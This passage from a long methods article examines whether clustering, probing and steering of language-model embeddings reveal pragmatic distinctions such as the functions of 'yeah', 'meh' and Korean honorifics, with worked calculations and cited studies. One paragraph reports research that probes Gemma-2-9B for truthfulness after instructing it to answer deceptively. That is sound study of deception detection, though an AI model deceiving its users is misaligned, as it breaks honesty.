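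They then reduced the differences to two dimensions with t-SNE and clustered them with DBSCAN, choosing the settings that maximised the silhouette score while keeping at least one cluster per particle. If they calculated the score on the t-SNE coordinates, as the order of steps suggests, it may greatly overstate how distinct the groups were in the original vectors. Finally, they labelled a random sample of 40 texts by function. The table gives each model's best silhouette score and the results for each particle.

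| Model | Best silhouette | Clusters: "lah", "meh", "hor" | ARI: "lah", "meh", "hor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingBERT | 0.436 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Trained on the next utterance | 0.413 | 1, 4, 3 | 0, 0.091, 0.142 |
| Trained on the missing particle | 0.395 | 1, 3, 4 | 0, 0.151, 0.194 |

SingBERT had the best silhouette scores, but it was the only model whose clusters did not match function for any particle. This is direct evidence that a high silhouette score needn't reflect function. SingBERT could score well simply by keeping "lah", "meh" and "hor" apart from one another.

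ARI is always 0 when all the uses are in one cluster, because every pair then shares a cluster and S equals E. The zeros therefore mean only that DBSCAN did not divide the particle at the settings with the best silhouette score. A smaller radius might have divided SingBERT's embeddings of "meh" into groups that matched its functions. For "lah", which no model divided, Foo and Ng suggest that friendliness and hostility are not mutually exclusive in most contexts.

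The positive values are low, although Foo and Ng report that they are statistically significant (p < 0.01). They may be low partly because three or four clusters can't match two functions exactly. The labels may also be unreliable. Foo and Ng don't report how well the annotators agreed or whether they knew the clusters, and the texts lacked tone of voice, which Foo and Ng say would make many of the functions easy to distinguish.

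The clusters also followed particular phrases. One cluster for "meh" contained utterances ending in "really meh", while two others contained utterances ending in "no meh", such as "good what no meh". Foo and Ng suggest that "really meh" signals surprise and "no meh" disagreement. If so, clusters based only on the word before "meh" would match the labels too. Even if speakers express the functions through these phrases, the vectors might encode only the phrases. "He fainted meh?" would be a better test, because it expresses surprise without "really".

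### Korean honorifics

*Identifying Linguistic Structures in Continuous Spaces* (Edmiston, 2021), an earlier study of politeness in Korean, has a similar problem. It examined four pairs of verb endings in KoBERT, a Korean version of BERT. Each pair has a casual and an honorific form, such as "-eo" and "-eoyo". The two kinds overlapped along the first two principal components but differed clearly along the sixth, so a standard two-dimensional PCA plot would not have shown the difference. Edmiston also used a self-organising map, which fits a grid of points to the vectors so that neighbouring points represent similar vectors. The map separated honorific from casual endings without using those labels.

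Edmiston judged the separation by eye, without a score such as ARI. More importantly, each ending in the study is always honorific or always casual, so the map may have separated the endings by form rather than by honorific meaning. Three of the four honorific endings finish in "-yo". A stricter test would be to find the direction that separates these three from their casual counterparts and check whether it also separates the fourth pair, "-ta" and "-seupnida". The texts came from Wikipedia and film subtitles, which probably differ in how often they use honorifics, so the source could also have contributed to the separation.

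### Simpler explanations for a match

| What the clusters may follow | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity or spelling | "Yeah" with a capital at the start of a turn | Use one spelling throughout |
| Neighbouring words | "really meh" and "no meh" | Matched wording, held-out phrasings, bag-of-words baseline |
| Position | Backchannels at the start of the input | Compare uses in the same position |
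| Length | Backchannels that are a whole turn | Compare turns of similar length |
| Punctuation | "yeah..." for hesitation | Remove the marks |
| Topic | More agreement about films than budgets | Shuffle labels within each topic |
| Speaker | One person who often hesitates | Shuffle labels within each speaker |
| Corpus | Telephone calls and map tasks | Cluster each corpus separately |

A useful first step is to calculate the clusters' ARI with each of these features. Suppose cluster 2 in the worked example consists of exactly the 20 uses of "yeah" that stand alone as a turn. The clusters then have an ARI of 1 with standing alone and 0.23 with function. Because grouping by standing alone gives identical clusters, it accounts for their whole match with function, and the clusters don't separate backchannels from agreements when both are one-word turns.

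Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, applied this method to clusters of single words with several meanings. For English, clusters from BERT's first layer had an ARI of 0.91 with the word's form, such as singular or plural, and 0.02 with its meaning as judged by people. In the last layer, these values were 0.39 and 0.12. Replacing each target word with its dictionary form lowered the ARI with form to 0.08 and raised the ARI with meaning to 0.16. Spelling had therefore hidden some of the information about meaning, but the clusters still matched meaning only weakly after its influence was removed.

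They also calculated each feature's ARI with random clusters and with the human labels. The comparison with the labels matters because form and meaning can be related, and if they are, even clusters that matched the labels perfectly would partly follow form. Position in the sentence had little effect in their data, with an ARI of about 0.01 in the last layer. Position may matter more elsewhere, since *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes evidence that BERT's vector for a word depends on the position of the sentence containing it.

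### Mixing texts from different sources

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, showed how strongly clusters can follow the source of a text. They combined documents from different sources, such as congressional bills and newspaper articles, and clustered them to try to recover 21 policy topics. They then applied a linear transformation that removes the correlation between the vectors and the source while changing the vectors as little as possible. For bills and newspapers, the ARI between clusters and topics rose in all ten models, for example from 0.15 to 0.27 in MiniLM.

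The effect can also depend heavily on the model. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, clustered summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources. They chose k by silhouette score, which gave k = 2 for both MiniLM and another model, E5-small. The two clusters matched the sources closely in E5-small (ARI 0.85) but only about as well as chance in MiniLM (ARI close to 0). Researchers therefore have to repeat this check for each model.

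The backchannel study combined telephone calls with map tasks in English and most often found two clusters for an expression. Those clusters could partly reflect the two collections, though nobody seems to have checked.

Removing information about the source from the vectors may also remove information about function if one corpus contains more backchannels, and it may leave some information about the source. After Kiepura and colleagues removed language information from the vectors of Swiss court summaries, a linear classifier could barely identify the language, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a small neural network still scored 0.92. Clustering each corpus separately avoids both problems if each is large enough.

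### Controls for wording and chance

Matching the wording is the most direct way to control for neighbouring words. The researcher collects or writes pairs in which the same utterance has different functions, such as "yeah, okay" after an explanation and after a proposal. A later section describes an experiment on speakers' intentions that does this. Annotators must relabel any rewritten examples, because small changes can alter the function. When Sorahi and colleagues translated "look, I don't think that's true" into German and back, it became "however, I do not believe that to be accurate", losing "look" and its conversational function.

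Researchers can hold out some phrasings to test whether the clusters still match the human labels when the wording is new. For "meh", they could compute cluster centres from utterances with "really meh" and "no meh", then assign utterances with other phrasings to the nearest centre. If the new utterances also match the labels, the clusters reflect more than those two phrases. For "yeah", they could hold out all uses followed by "but" or "absolutely".

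A bag-of-words baseline represents each use by counting the words around it, ignoring their order. The researcher clusters these counts with the same method and the same k. If the result matches function as well as the model's clusters do, nearby vocabulary is enough to explain the match. The model might still represent function in a richer way, but the clusters would not be evidence that it does. For a fair comparison, the counts should cover only text that can affect the model's vector, so for a causal model they should exclude everything after the expression.

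Comparing a model with an untrained copy shows how much of the result comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In one of the paper's experiments, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. These results are for probes, but clusters from an untrained model could also match human labels.

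The number of untrained copies limits how strong the evidence can be. By the formula from the earlier test on simulated data, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

Shuffling the labels tests whether their match with the clusters could be due to chance. An unrestricted shuffle does not rule out the other explanations, because it also breaks the link between function and speaker, topic or wording. Suppose one speaker says "yeah" mostly to agree and another mostly as a backchannel. Clusters that only separate the two speakers will match the real labels better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling only within each speaker's uses preserves those habits, so if the clusters still match the real labels better, the habits alone can't explain it. The same method works within a topic or among uses that follow the same word.

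### When the labels may be wrong

A researcher whose clusters don't match the labels can sometimes reasonably blame the human categories. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) gives an artificial example in which one class forms two widely separated groups, and another in which two classes form a single dense group. In both cases, a good clustering algorithm would produce clusters that don't match the labels. The low agreement between annotators suggests that the linguistic categories for "yeah" are also open to dispute.

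But if a match counts as evidence that the model understands pragmatics and a mismatch counts as evidence against the labels, no result can count against the model. The new categories' better fit to the vectors doesn't solve this problem. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), data with six labelled classes appeared to form three groups, and labels from a clustering algorithm fitted the plot better than the original ones. This was to be expected, because the algorithm had derived its labels from the same data.

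Independent evidence must come from something that neither the model nor the clustering algorithm used. For a model that reads only transcripts, the sound of each "yeah" is a good option. In Switchboard, responses labelled as agreement lasted 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.33 for those labelled as encouraging the speaker to continue, and the pitch of the agreements fell more steeply. This supports the human categories to some extent, though the annotators listened to the recordings and may have relied on those differences. If two clusters cut across the human labels, but identically worded responses differed in length or pitch between them, that would be better evidence for a new category, because the model had no access to the sound.

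In a causal model, later text can't affect the vector, so the researcher can also look at what the other person does next. If a change of subject follows one cluster of supposed backchannels much more often than the others, that would suggest those uses signal a loss of interest.

People should also be able to learn the new category. The researcher could write a definition from the clusters in half of the conversations and give it to annotators who have not seen the clusters. If the annotators can apply the definition consistently to the other half, and their labels match the clusters in that half better than the old categories do, the objection to the old categories becomes credible.

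## Why a model can hold a distinction that no cluster shows

Clusters may fail to match human labels because the labels are wrong. A more ordinary explanation is that the difference between the categories is present in the vectors but isn't prominent enough for k-means to divide the vectors along it (see the first section on prominence).

### A readable feature that k-means misses

Suppose the vector for each "yeah" has two numbers. The first is around +3 or −3, depending on feature A, which might be the topic. The second is around +1 or −1, depending on feature B, which might be agreement or backchannel. The two features are independent, all four combinations are equally common, and both numbers contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

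Feature A contributes 3² = 9 to the variance, feature B contributes 1² = 1, and the noise contributes 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. B therefore accounts for 1/10.5 of the total, or about 9.5%. A linear probe can still read B correctly about 97.7% of the time by checking whether the second number is positive, because it makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction.

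K-means with k = 2 divides the points by A because the average squared distance to the centres is then 1.5, compared with 9.5 for a division by B. Each cluster then contains equal numbers of agreements and backchannels, so the clusters match B no better than chance.

With k = 4, k-means would find all four combinations and reveal B. But the silhouette score is higher with two clusters. With two, a point's average distance is about 1.5 to other points in its own cluster and 6.2 to points in the other cluster, which gives a score of about 0.76. With four, the distances are about 0.9 within the cluster and 2.1 to the nearest other cluster, and the score is about 0.58. A researcher who picks the k with the highest score would therefore choose two clusters and miss B.

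Unlike k-means, the probe can give the first number a weight of zero, so making A larger doesn't affect its accuracy. If A were ±30 instead of ±3, B's share of the variance would fall to about 0.1%, but the probe would still be right 97.7% of the time.

Standardising the two numbers would solve this problem, because four clusters would then score over 0.6 and two about 0.5. But it works only when each feature has its own dimension. If the model stored A + B and A − B instead, the two dimensions would have equal variance and standardising would change nothing. A researcher who knows what A is can subtract from each vector the average of all vectors with the same value of A, and k-means will then find B. In practice, the hard part is knowing which features to subtract.

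### Networks that learned both features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found the same pattern in networks that had demonstrably learned both features. In their simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary digits and answered two separate yes/no questions. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. After training, the network answered both correctly on new inputs.

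Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained around 5%. The network needed each feature for one yes/no answer, so the gap doesn't reflect any difference in their importance to the task.

In a plot of the first two principal components, the vectors formed two clean clusters, divided only by the easy feature. The hard feature appeared in the third component. When the researchers trained networks on two, three or four easy features, the hard one moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth component, respectively. The hard feature was easier to see in t-SNE plots when there were few easy features, but with four it was difficult to make out without labels.

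To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between vectors with and without each feature, then shifted the vectors by a multiple of that difference in either direction. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input and did not change the other answer unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its two groups of vectors were closer together. The network therefore used the hard feature even though it was not prominent in the vectors.

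### Why some features take up more variance

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A second cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true, for example, it can compute "at least one, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate results, so the variance involved in the computation may be spread over several patterns, with the final answer explaining only some of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first. A large gap remained when they counted the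 patterns without changing the training order.

How often a feature occurs matters too. Among features of equal difficulty, those present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than those present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network gets less practice on rare features, but part of the effect is simple arithmetic. If the vectors with and without a feature are a distance d apart on average, and a proportion p of the examples have it, the feature contributes

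p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. That is 0.25d² for a feature in half of the examples and 0.09d² for one in a tenth, even if the network separates both equally well.

The experiments closest to language used transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences generated from a grammar. Just before the output, the identity of a noun, such as the main subject, explained far more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural. The researchers attributed this to the number of possible answers, since a noun can be any of many words but only singular or plural. The ranking of features depends on the layer, because sentence structure explained the most variance in the part of the model that processes the input.

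The bias towards easy features has exceptions. One kind of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour first. In the small networks, some common training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. All of these models were small and used artificial data, so we can't apply the figures of 50% and 5% to LLaMA-3 or BERT.

Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the right answer. Such a system uses its features systematically, yet clustering and linear probes may reveal none of them. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and the researchers suggest that this kind of inefficiency may push real networks towards simpler formats.

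They still see a point in analysing representations. The easy features that dominate the plots do affect the network's behaviour, so a cluster that follows one of them is informative. But the bias could leave an account incomplete, and they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect. They don't expect a new measure to solve this by itself, because a measure that disregarded variance would treat meaningless noise the same as real features.

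### Large language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, produced the same kind of failure in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave it film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative, and used k-means to split the reviews into two groups by the model's internal vectors. The groups matched the reviews' sentiment well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the new groups matched the added word well, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

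The clusters reflected a bigger difference among the vectors, but the vectors still contained the sentiment. It was visible, though less prominent, in a plot of the first three principal components, and a classifier trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the random word with a more natural distraction, the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice on whether the review was positive. The groups again matched the distraction, Alice's opinion, instead of the review. They add that the groups may reflect only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice in the prompt, rather than her opinion.

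The largest differences between vectors may have little effect on the model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tested this in six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, two directions carry 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them did almost no harm to the model's predictions. Keeping only the top 32 principal components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, from 29 to 269.

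Quemy also moved GPT-2's vectors by a fixed distance in various directions and measured the change in the output probabilities.

| Directions | Average change in output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| The eight with the most variance | 0.12 |
| Eight random ones | 0.56 |
| Eight chosen for their influence on the output | 6.0 |

K-means on these vectors would mainly divide them along directions that hardly affect what the model predicts. Applying PCA first wouldn't help, because PCA keeps those directions. The experiment removed only the variation along those directions and kept the average value, which may explain why setting dominant dimensions to zero did more damage in some studies.

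In the last layers of Pythia and Qwen, the variance was spread over many more directions than in GPT-2's, and keeping the highest-variance directions preserved the predictions about as well as keeping the directions that most affect the output. In Qwen's middle layers, however, the variance was as concentrated as in GPT-2's last layer. All six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity, so 100 principal components probably leave out information that a model uses. Quemy tested the models on encyclopedia articles and simple stories, not dialogue.

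Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports similar damage in the middle layers of GPT-2, where keeping only eight components, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Salfati describes a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This is a useful way to think about the problem, but Salfati also found roughly equal sensitivity in all directions, in which case importance would depend only on variance. The large differences in sensitivity that Quemy measured seem to explain the damage better, although they come from a different layer.

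### Clusters that describe a model only on familiar data

A cluster analysis can also seem complete because the researcher has tested it only on data similar to the data it came from. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem by building this kind of simplification into the model and checking whether the model's predictions changed.

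Researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Its second layer does this by comparing queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention. These vectors largely reflect how deeply each bracket is nested. The researchers replaced every query and key with the nearest k-means centre. In a separate test, they kept only the first few directions found by a method closely related to PCA.

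On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model needed only four directions to agree with the original on nearly every prediction. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model departed from it considerably. The version with cluster centres showed the same kind of gap, so anyone who judged the original by its clusters would have underestimated it. The simplified models kept a coarse feature, whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. As a result, their attention tended to land an even number of positions away from the right bracket.

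A different simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the model look more capable than it was. When the researchers put all the attention on the single highest-scoring bracket, the model behaved like the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better.

The researchers repeated the test with the direction-based method on larger models trained to complete Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, where simplifying one part of the attention cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. But the researchers found no gap for more deeply nested Java code, or for a test in which a model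 had to use a familiar verb in new combinations.

Friedman and colleagues think fitting the clusters to more varied data could close some of these gaps, though features with little variance might still be lost. This suggests testing the clusters on a kind of conversation they were not fitted to. Clusters of "yeah" from friendly telephone calls might miss a distinction that the model needs in a medical consultation, where "yeah" can mean that the patient consents to treatment or is only listening.

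### How small the difference could be for "yeah"

The backchannel study doesn't report how much of the variance among the vectors for "yeah" comes from pragmatic function. There are reasons to expect a small share, though this is an inference from other features and other models. Topics and neighbouring words can take thousands of values, like the nouns in the transformer experiment, while function has perhaps six. Function can also depend on a combination of things, such as what the other speaker has just said and how the reply continues, which makes it more like the hard feature than the easy one. Even the difference between noun and verb, which is much better defined, explained only a few per cent of the variance in the study by Houghton and colleagues. When a study compares several expressions at once, differences between the words themselves are also likely to explain more of the variance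 than function does.

Clustering is even more likely to miss rare functions, because they contribute less to the variance. In the conversations that Freeman and colleagues recorded, 75% of the common uses of "yeah" expressed agreement and 2.3% expressed reluctance. By the formula above, if a model separated each function from the other uses by the same distance d, agreement would contribute about 0.19d² to the variance and reluctance about 0.02d², roughly an eighth as much.

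A small share of the variance also lowers the silhouette score, as in the earlier calculation with varied topics. If two equally common functions explain a share r of the variance, and the rest is spread over many dimensions, even a perfect grouping by function scores only about

1 − √((1 − r)/(1 + r))

If function explains 5% of the variance (r = 5%), the correct grouping scores 0.05, compared with 0.42 at r = 50%. At 5%, the correct grouping would therefore look like a failure, and a search for the highest score would almost certainly select a different one.

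A researcher can estimate r from a labelled sample by taking the squared distance of each function's average vector from the overall average, weighting it by how common the function is, adding up the results and dividing by the total variance. Calculating the averages on half of the conversations and r on the other half avoids counting chance differences. The same calculation shows how much of the variance topic, speaker and position account for. If their shares are much larger than r, the researcher can subtract the average for each topic or speaker and cluster again, provided that function doesn't depend too closely on topic or speaker.

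If function still explains only 1% or 2% after that, we should expect to find no matching clusters, and their absence is almost no evidence that the model lacks the distinction. Such a small share also wouldn't show that the distinction is unimportant to the model, since Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, changed a model's replies by steering it along a direction related to what the sender wanted.

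## Checking the result with probes, interventions and behaviour

A trained probe can detect a distinction that explains too little of the variance for k-means to find. A researcher whose clusters don't match the labels should therefore train a probe before concluding that the model lacks the distinction. A good probe score also needs checking, because the probe may have learned the task itself from the labels or found information that the model never uses.

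### Is the probe doing the work itself?

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing back to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. It's hard to say whether a probe's score, such as Belinkov's example of 87.8%, is high or low, yet researchers often took a high score as a sign that the model encoded a property and a low score as a sign that it didn't. A probe that always answered "agreement" would score 75% on the uses of "yeah" that Freeman and colleagues counted, and probes on untrained models can also score well.

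Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter comparison in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on those labels. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so memorization could explain most of its accuracy. Scores of 92% and 60% would be more convincing, despite the lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be selective and more flexible ones didn't.

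This control needs adapting for a study of "yeah", where every example is the same word and would get the same random label. The researcher could give a random label to each preceding word instead, so that every "yeah" after "it" has one label and every "yeah" after "road" has another. If the probe learns these labels easily, it may also be memorising neighbouring words when it learns the real labels.

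Voita and Titov suggested measuring description length, which combines a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to reach it. For example, a sender might transmit the labels for 1,000 uses of "yeah", half of them agreement and half backchannels, to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each label takes one bit, or 1,000 bits in total. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, the label takes −log₂ p bits. One way to calculate the total is to send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each batch, so a probe that needs many examples uses more bits on the early batches.

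Suppose probes on two layers both end up 90% accurate and always give their answer a probability of 0.9. Encoding each label then takes 0.47 bits on average. If one probe reaches this level after 50 of 1,000 labels and the other after 500, and both guess until then at 1 bit per label, the totals are about 496 and 734 bits. The probes end up equally accurate, but the distinction is much easier to extract from the layer whose probe needed only 50 labels.

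Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes because they are less able to learn the task themselves. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most powerful probe available, to estimate all the information in the vectors. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) finds no consensus and reports results for both a linear probe and a small neural network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a linear probe can miss information that is present, and describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. For "yeah", it makes sense to start with a linear probe and try a small network if that fails, using the same controls for both.

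Belinkov puts clustering at the simple end of this range because it infers categories without training new parameters. Unlike a probe, it also doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance, so it can suggest a category that nobody had thought to label. A probe can then test whether that category can also be identified from the embeddings of new conversations.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

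A probe can predict a property that is useless for the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors.

To test for use, a researcher has to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes. One method removes the probe's direction from each vector h:

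h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 2) and u is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the training and removal several times in a procedure called amnesic probing. They then measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words, and found that removing some properties that probes detect easily made little difference.

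In an earlier study with a more encouraging result, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's vectors, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. So a probe sometimes identifies information that the model uses, but the probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about what the presence of information proves.

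The features that best match a probe can be mostly different from those that most affect a model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's vectors into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly ablating it, or removing it from the model's internal state, affected the answer. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

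Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13–27% of the statements, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The first figure is high partly because the researchers had selected those features for their effect on the answer. The 6% result is more informative because it shows that most of what the probe relied on had little influence on the model.

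The best layer for reading a property may not be the best layer for changing it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, a probe along one direction worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but changing the vectors along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, a similar probe worked at some layers, but changing the vectors along its direction had no effect at any of them.

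### Messages that end the same way

Kwon combined several of these controls in a study of people who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Each of 60 objects appears in two messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening reveals what the sender wants. In one message, the sender is proud of the object and doesn't usually share such things, and in the other, the sender asks the model to be blunt. Kwon wrote eight pairs of openings, so the 120 messages share 16 openings.

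For each message, Kwon took Qwen2.5-3B's vector at the last position before the reply. Kwon then trained a linear probe on messages with seven pairs of openings and tested it on messages with the eighth. Its accuracy was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A bag-of-words classifier scored 48% on the same test, no better than guessing, so the vocabulary of the openings wasn't enough to classify the messages. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61% at these layers.

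The gradual rise also suggests that the model computes the sender's intent as it processes the message. When Kwon let the probe rely on familiar wording, it scored 100% even at layer 6. Only the senders who wanted criticism had made a request, so the probe might have been detecting requests rather than intent. To check this, Kwon rewrote the other openings as requests too, such as a plea to celebrate without giving notes. The probe still reached 96–100% at the best layer in four models, compared with 69% for bag-of-words. The perfect score in the main test comes from only eight new pairs of openings, so it is weaker evidence than 120 independent successes would be.

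The model's replies were much less reliable than the probe. When the sender wanted recognition, only 65% of the replies were consistent with that wish, and the rest offered unrequested feedback. Kwon identified these offers with a list of typical phrases. On a sample of 60 replies, the list agreed fairly well (κ = 0.74) with the majority view of three human raters, one of whom was Kwon.

Kwon then steered the model while it wrote its reply, by adding a vector at layer 30:

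h′ = h + αnu

Here u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the vectors at that layer, and α is the dose. With α = 0.5, 82% of the replies respected the wish for recognition, and with α = 1, 98% did. Higher doses made the text incoherent. For comparison, an explicit instruction in the prompt led to 93% of replies respecting the wish, while a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for reduced the share to 45%.

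At α = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical vector at that layer. A change this large may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so the experiment shows that the direction can control the reply but is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction.

Kwon also compared the probe's direction with 48 random ones of the same length. On 24 messages, steering along the probe's direction towards criticism produced 17 replies with feedback, and steering towards recognition produced 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference for any random direction was 13. The steering was also fairly indiscriminate. In two of the Qwen models, when people had asked for feedback, it cut the share of replies that gave any from about 80% to about 10%.

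### Six models, and wishes that people don't state

The probe reached 100% in all six models that Kwon tested in full, but their default behaviour differed.

| Model | Layer steered | Respects wish by default | Respects wish when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 of 36 | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 of 48 | 82% | 90% |
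| Mistral-7B | 22 of 32 | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 of 32 | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The other three already respected the wish most of the time, so steering had little to improve. Behavioural scores ranged from 57% to 93% even when the probe scored 100%. Kwon chose most of the steering layers using the same messages used to measure the effect, which can inflate the measured improvement. However, the improvement persisted in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B when Kwon chose the layer using half of the objects and tested it on the other half.

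The evidence is weaker for wishes that senders only imply. A sender probably wants appreciation for a birthday present for their mother, but criticism of something going into a portfolio. Probes distinguished these cases with 87–95% accuracy, but a bag-of-words baseline reached 65%, so the wording partly revealed the difference. Messages about birthday presents also sound warmer than those about portfolios. To check whether the probes relied on this warmth, Kwon trained them on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to 83% in Qwen2.5-3B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B.

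Kwon also tested whether probes could tell if people describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help when, again, they didn't say which. Probes scored 71–86%, compared with 57% for bag-of-words. Steering failed here, because the probe's direction changed the replies no more than random directions did. This may be the closest case to "yeah", whose function speakers almost never state. It offers evidence that the information is present, but none that it affects the replies.

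### Why a difference between averages may not steer a model

In the study of recognition and criticism, Kwon first tried steering at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, by adding the difference between the average vectors of two groups of messages. This didn't move the replies in the intended direction, and adding more of it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Steering worked only after Kwon switched to the probe's direction and to a later layer. Kwon didn't test the two changes separately, so we can't tell which one mattered.

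Another of Kwon's results suggests that the choice of layer was at least part of the reason. When Kwon compared layers, steering at layer 24 left the share of suitable replies at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon's description of the method implies that this comparison used the probe's direction at every layer, which would mean that the probe's direction also failed at layer 24. Steering with the difference between averages at layer 30 remains untested.

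A simple calculation shows why the direction could matter as well. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by 2 in one dimension, where the standard deviation within each group is 4, and by 1 in another, where it is 0.5. The difference between the averages is (2, 1), which points mostly along the first dimension. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives

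(2/16, 1/0.25) = (0.125, 4)

This points almost entirely along the second dimension, where the groups hardly overlap. Adding the difference between averages would mainly change the first dimension, which might reflect topic or some other tendency of the model.

The difference between two cluster centres is also a difference between averages, so shifting a model's vectors by it may not control the model. The risk is greater than in Kwon's study, because k-means chooses its groups along directions with high variance, while Kwon's groups came from known intentions. But shifting vectors by the average difference reliably flipped the answer in the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, and Kwon cites research in which this was enough to make models follow instructions about format and length. A researcher who wants to claim that a model uses its clusters has to test the shift, and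 should compare its effect with that of random shifts of the same length.

### Constraints that models encode but don't act on

If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) collected 100 such scenarios and wrote several versions of each, including one that left the constraint unstated, one that removed it and one that stated it.

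A linear probe identified whether the constraint applied, with an accuracy of 94.5% in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the right answer (rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22).

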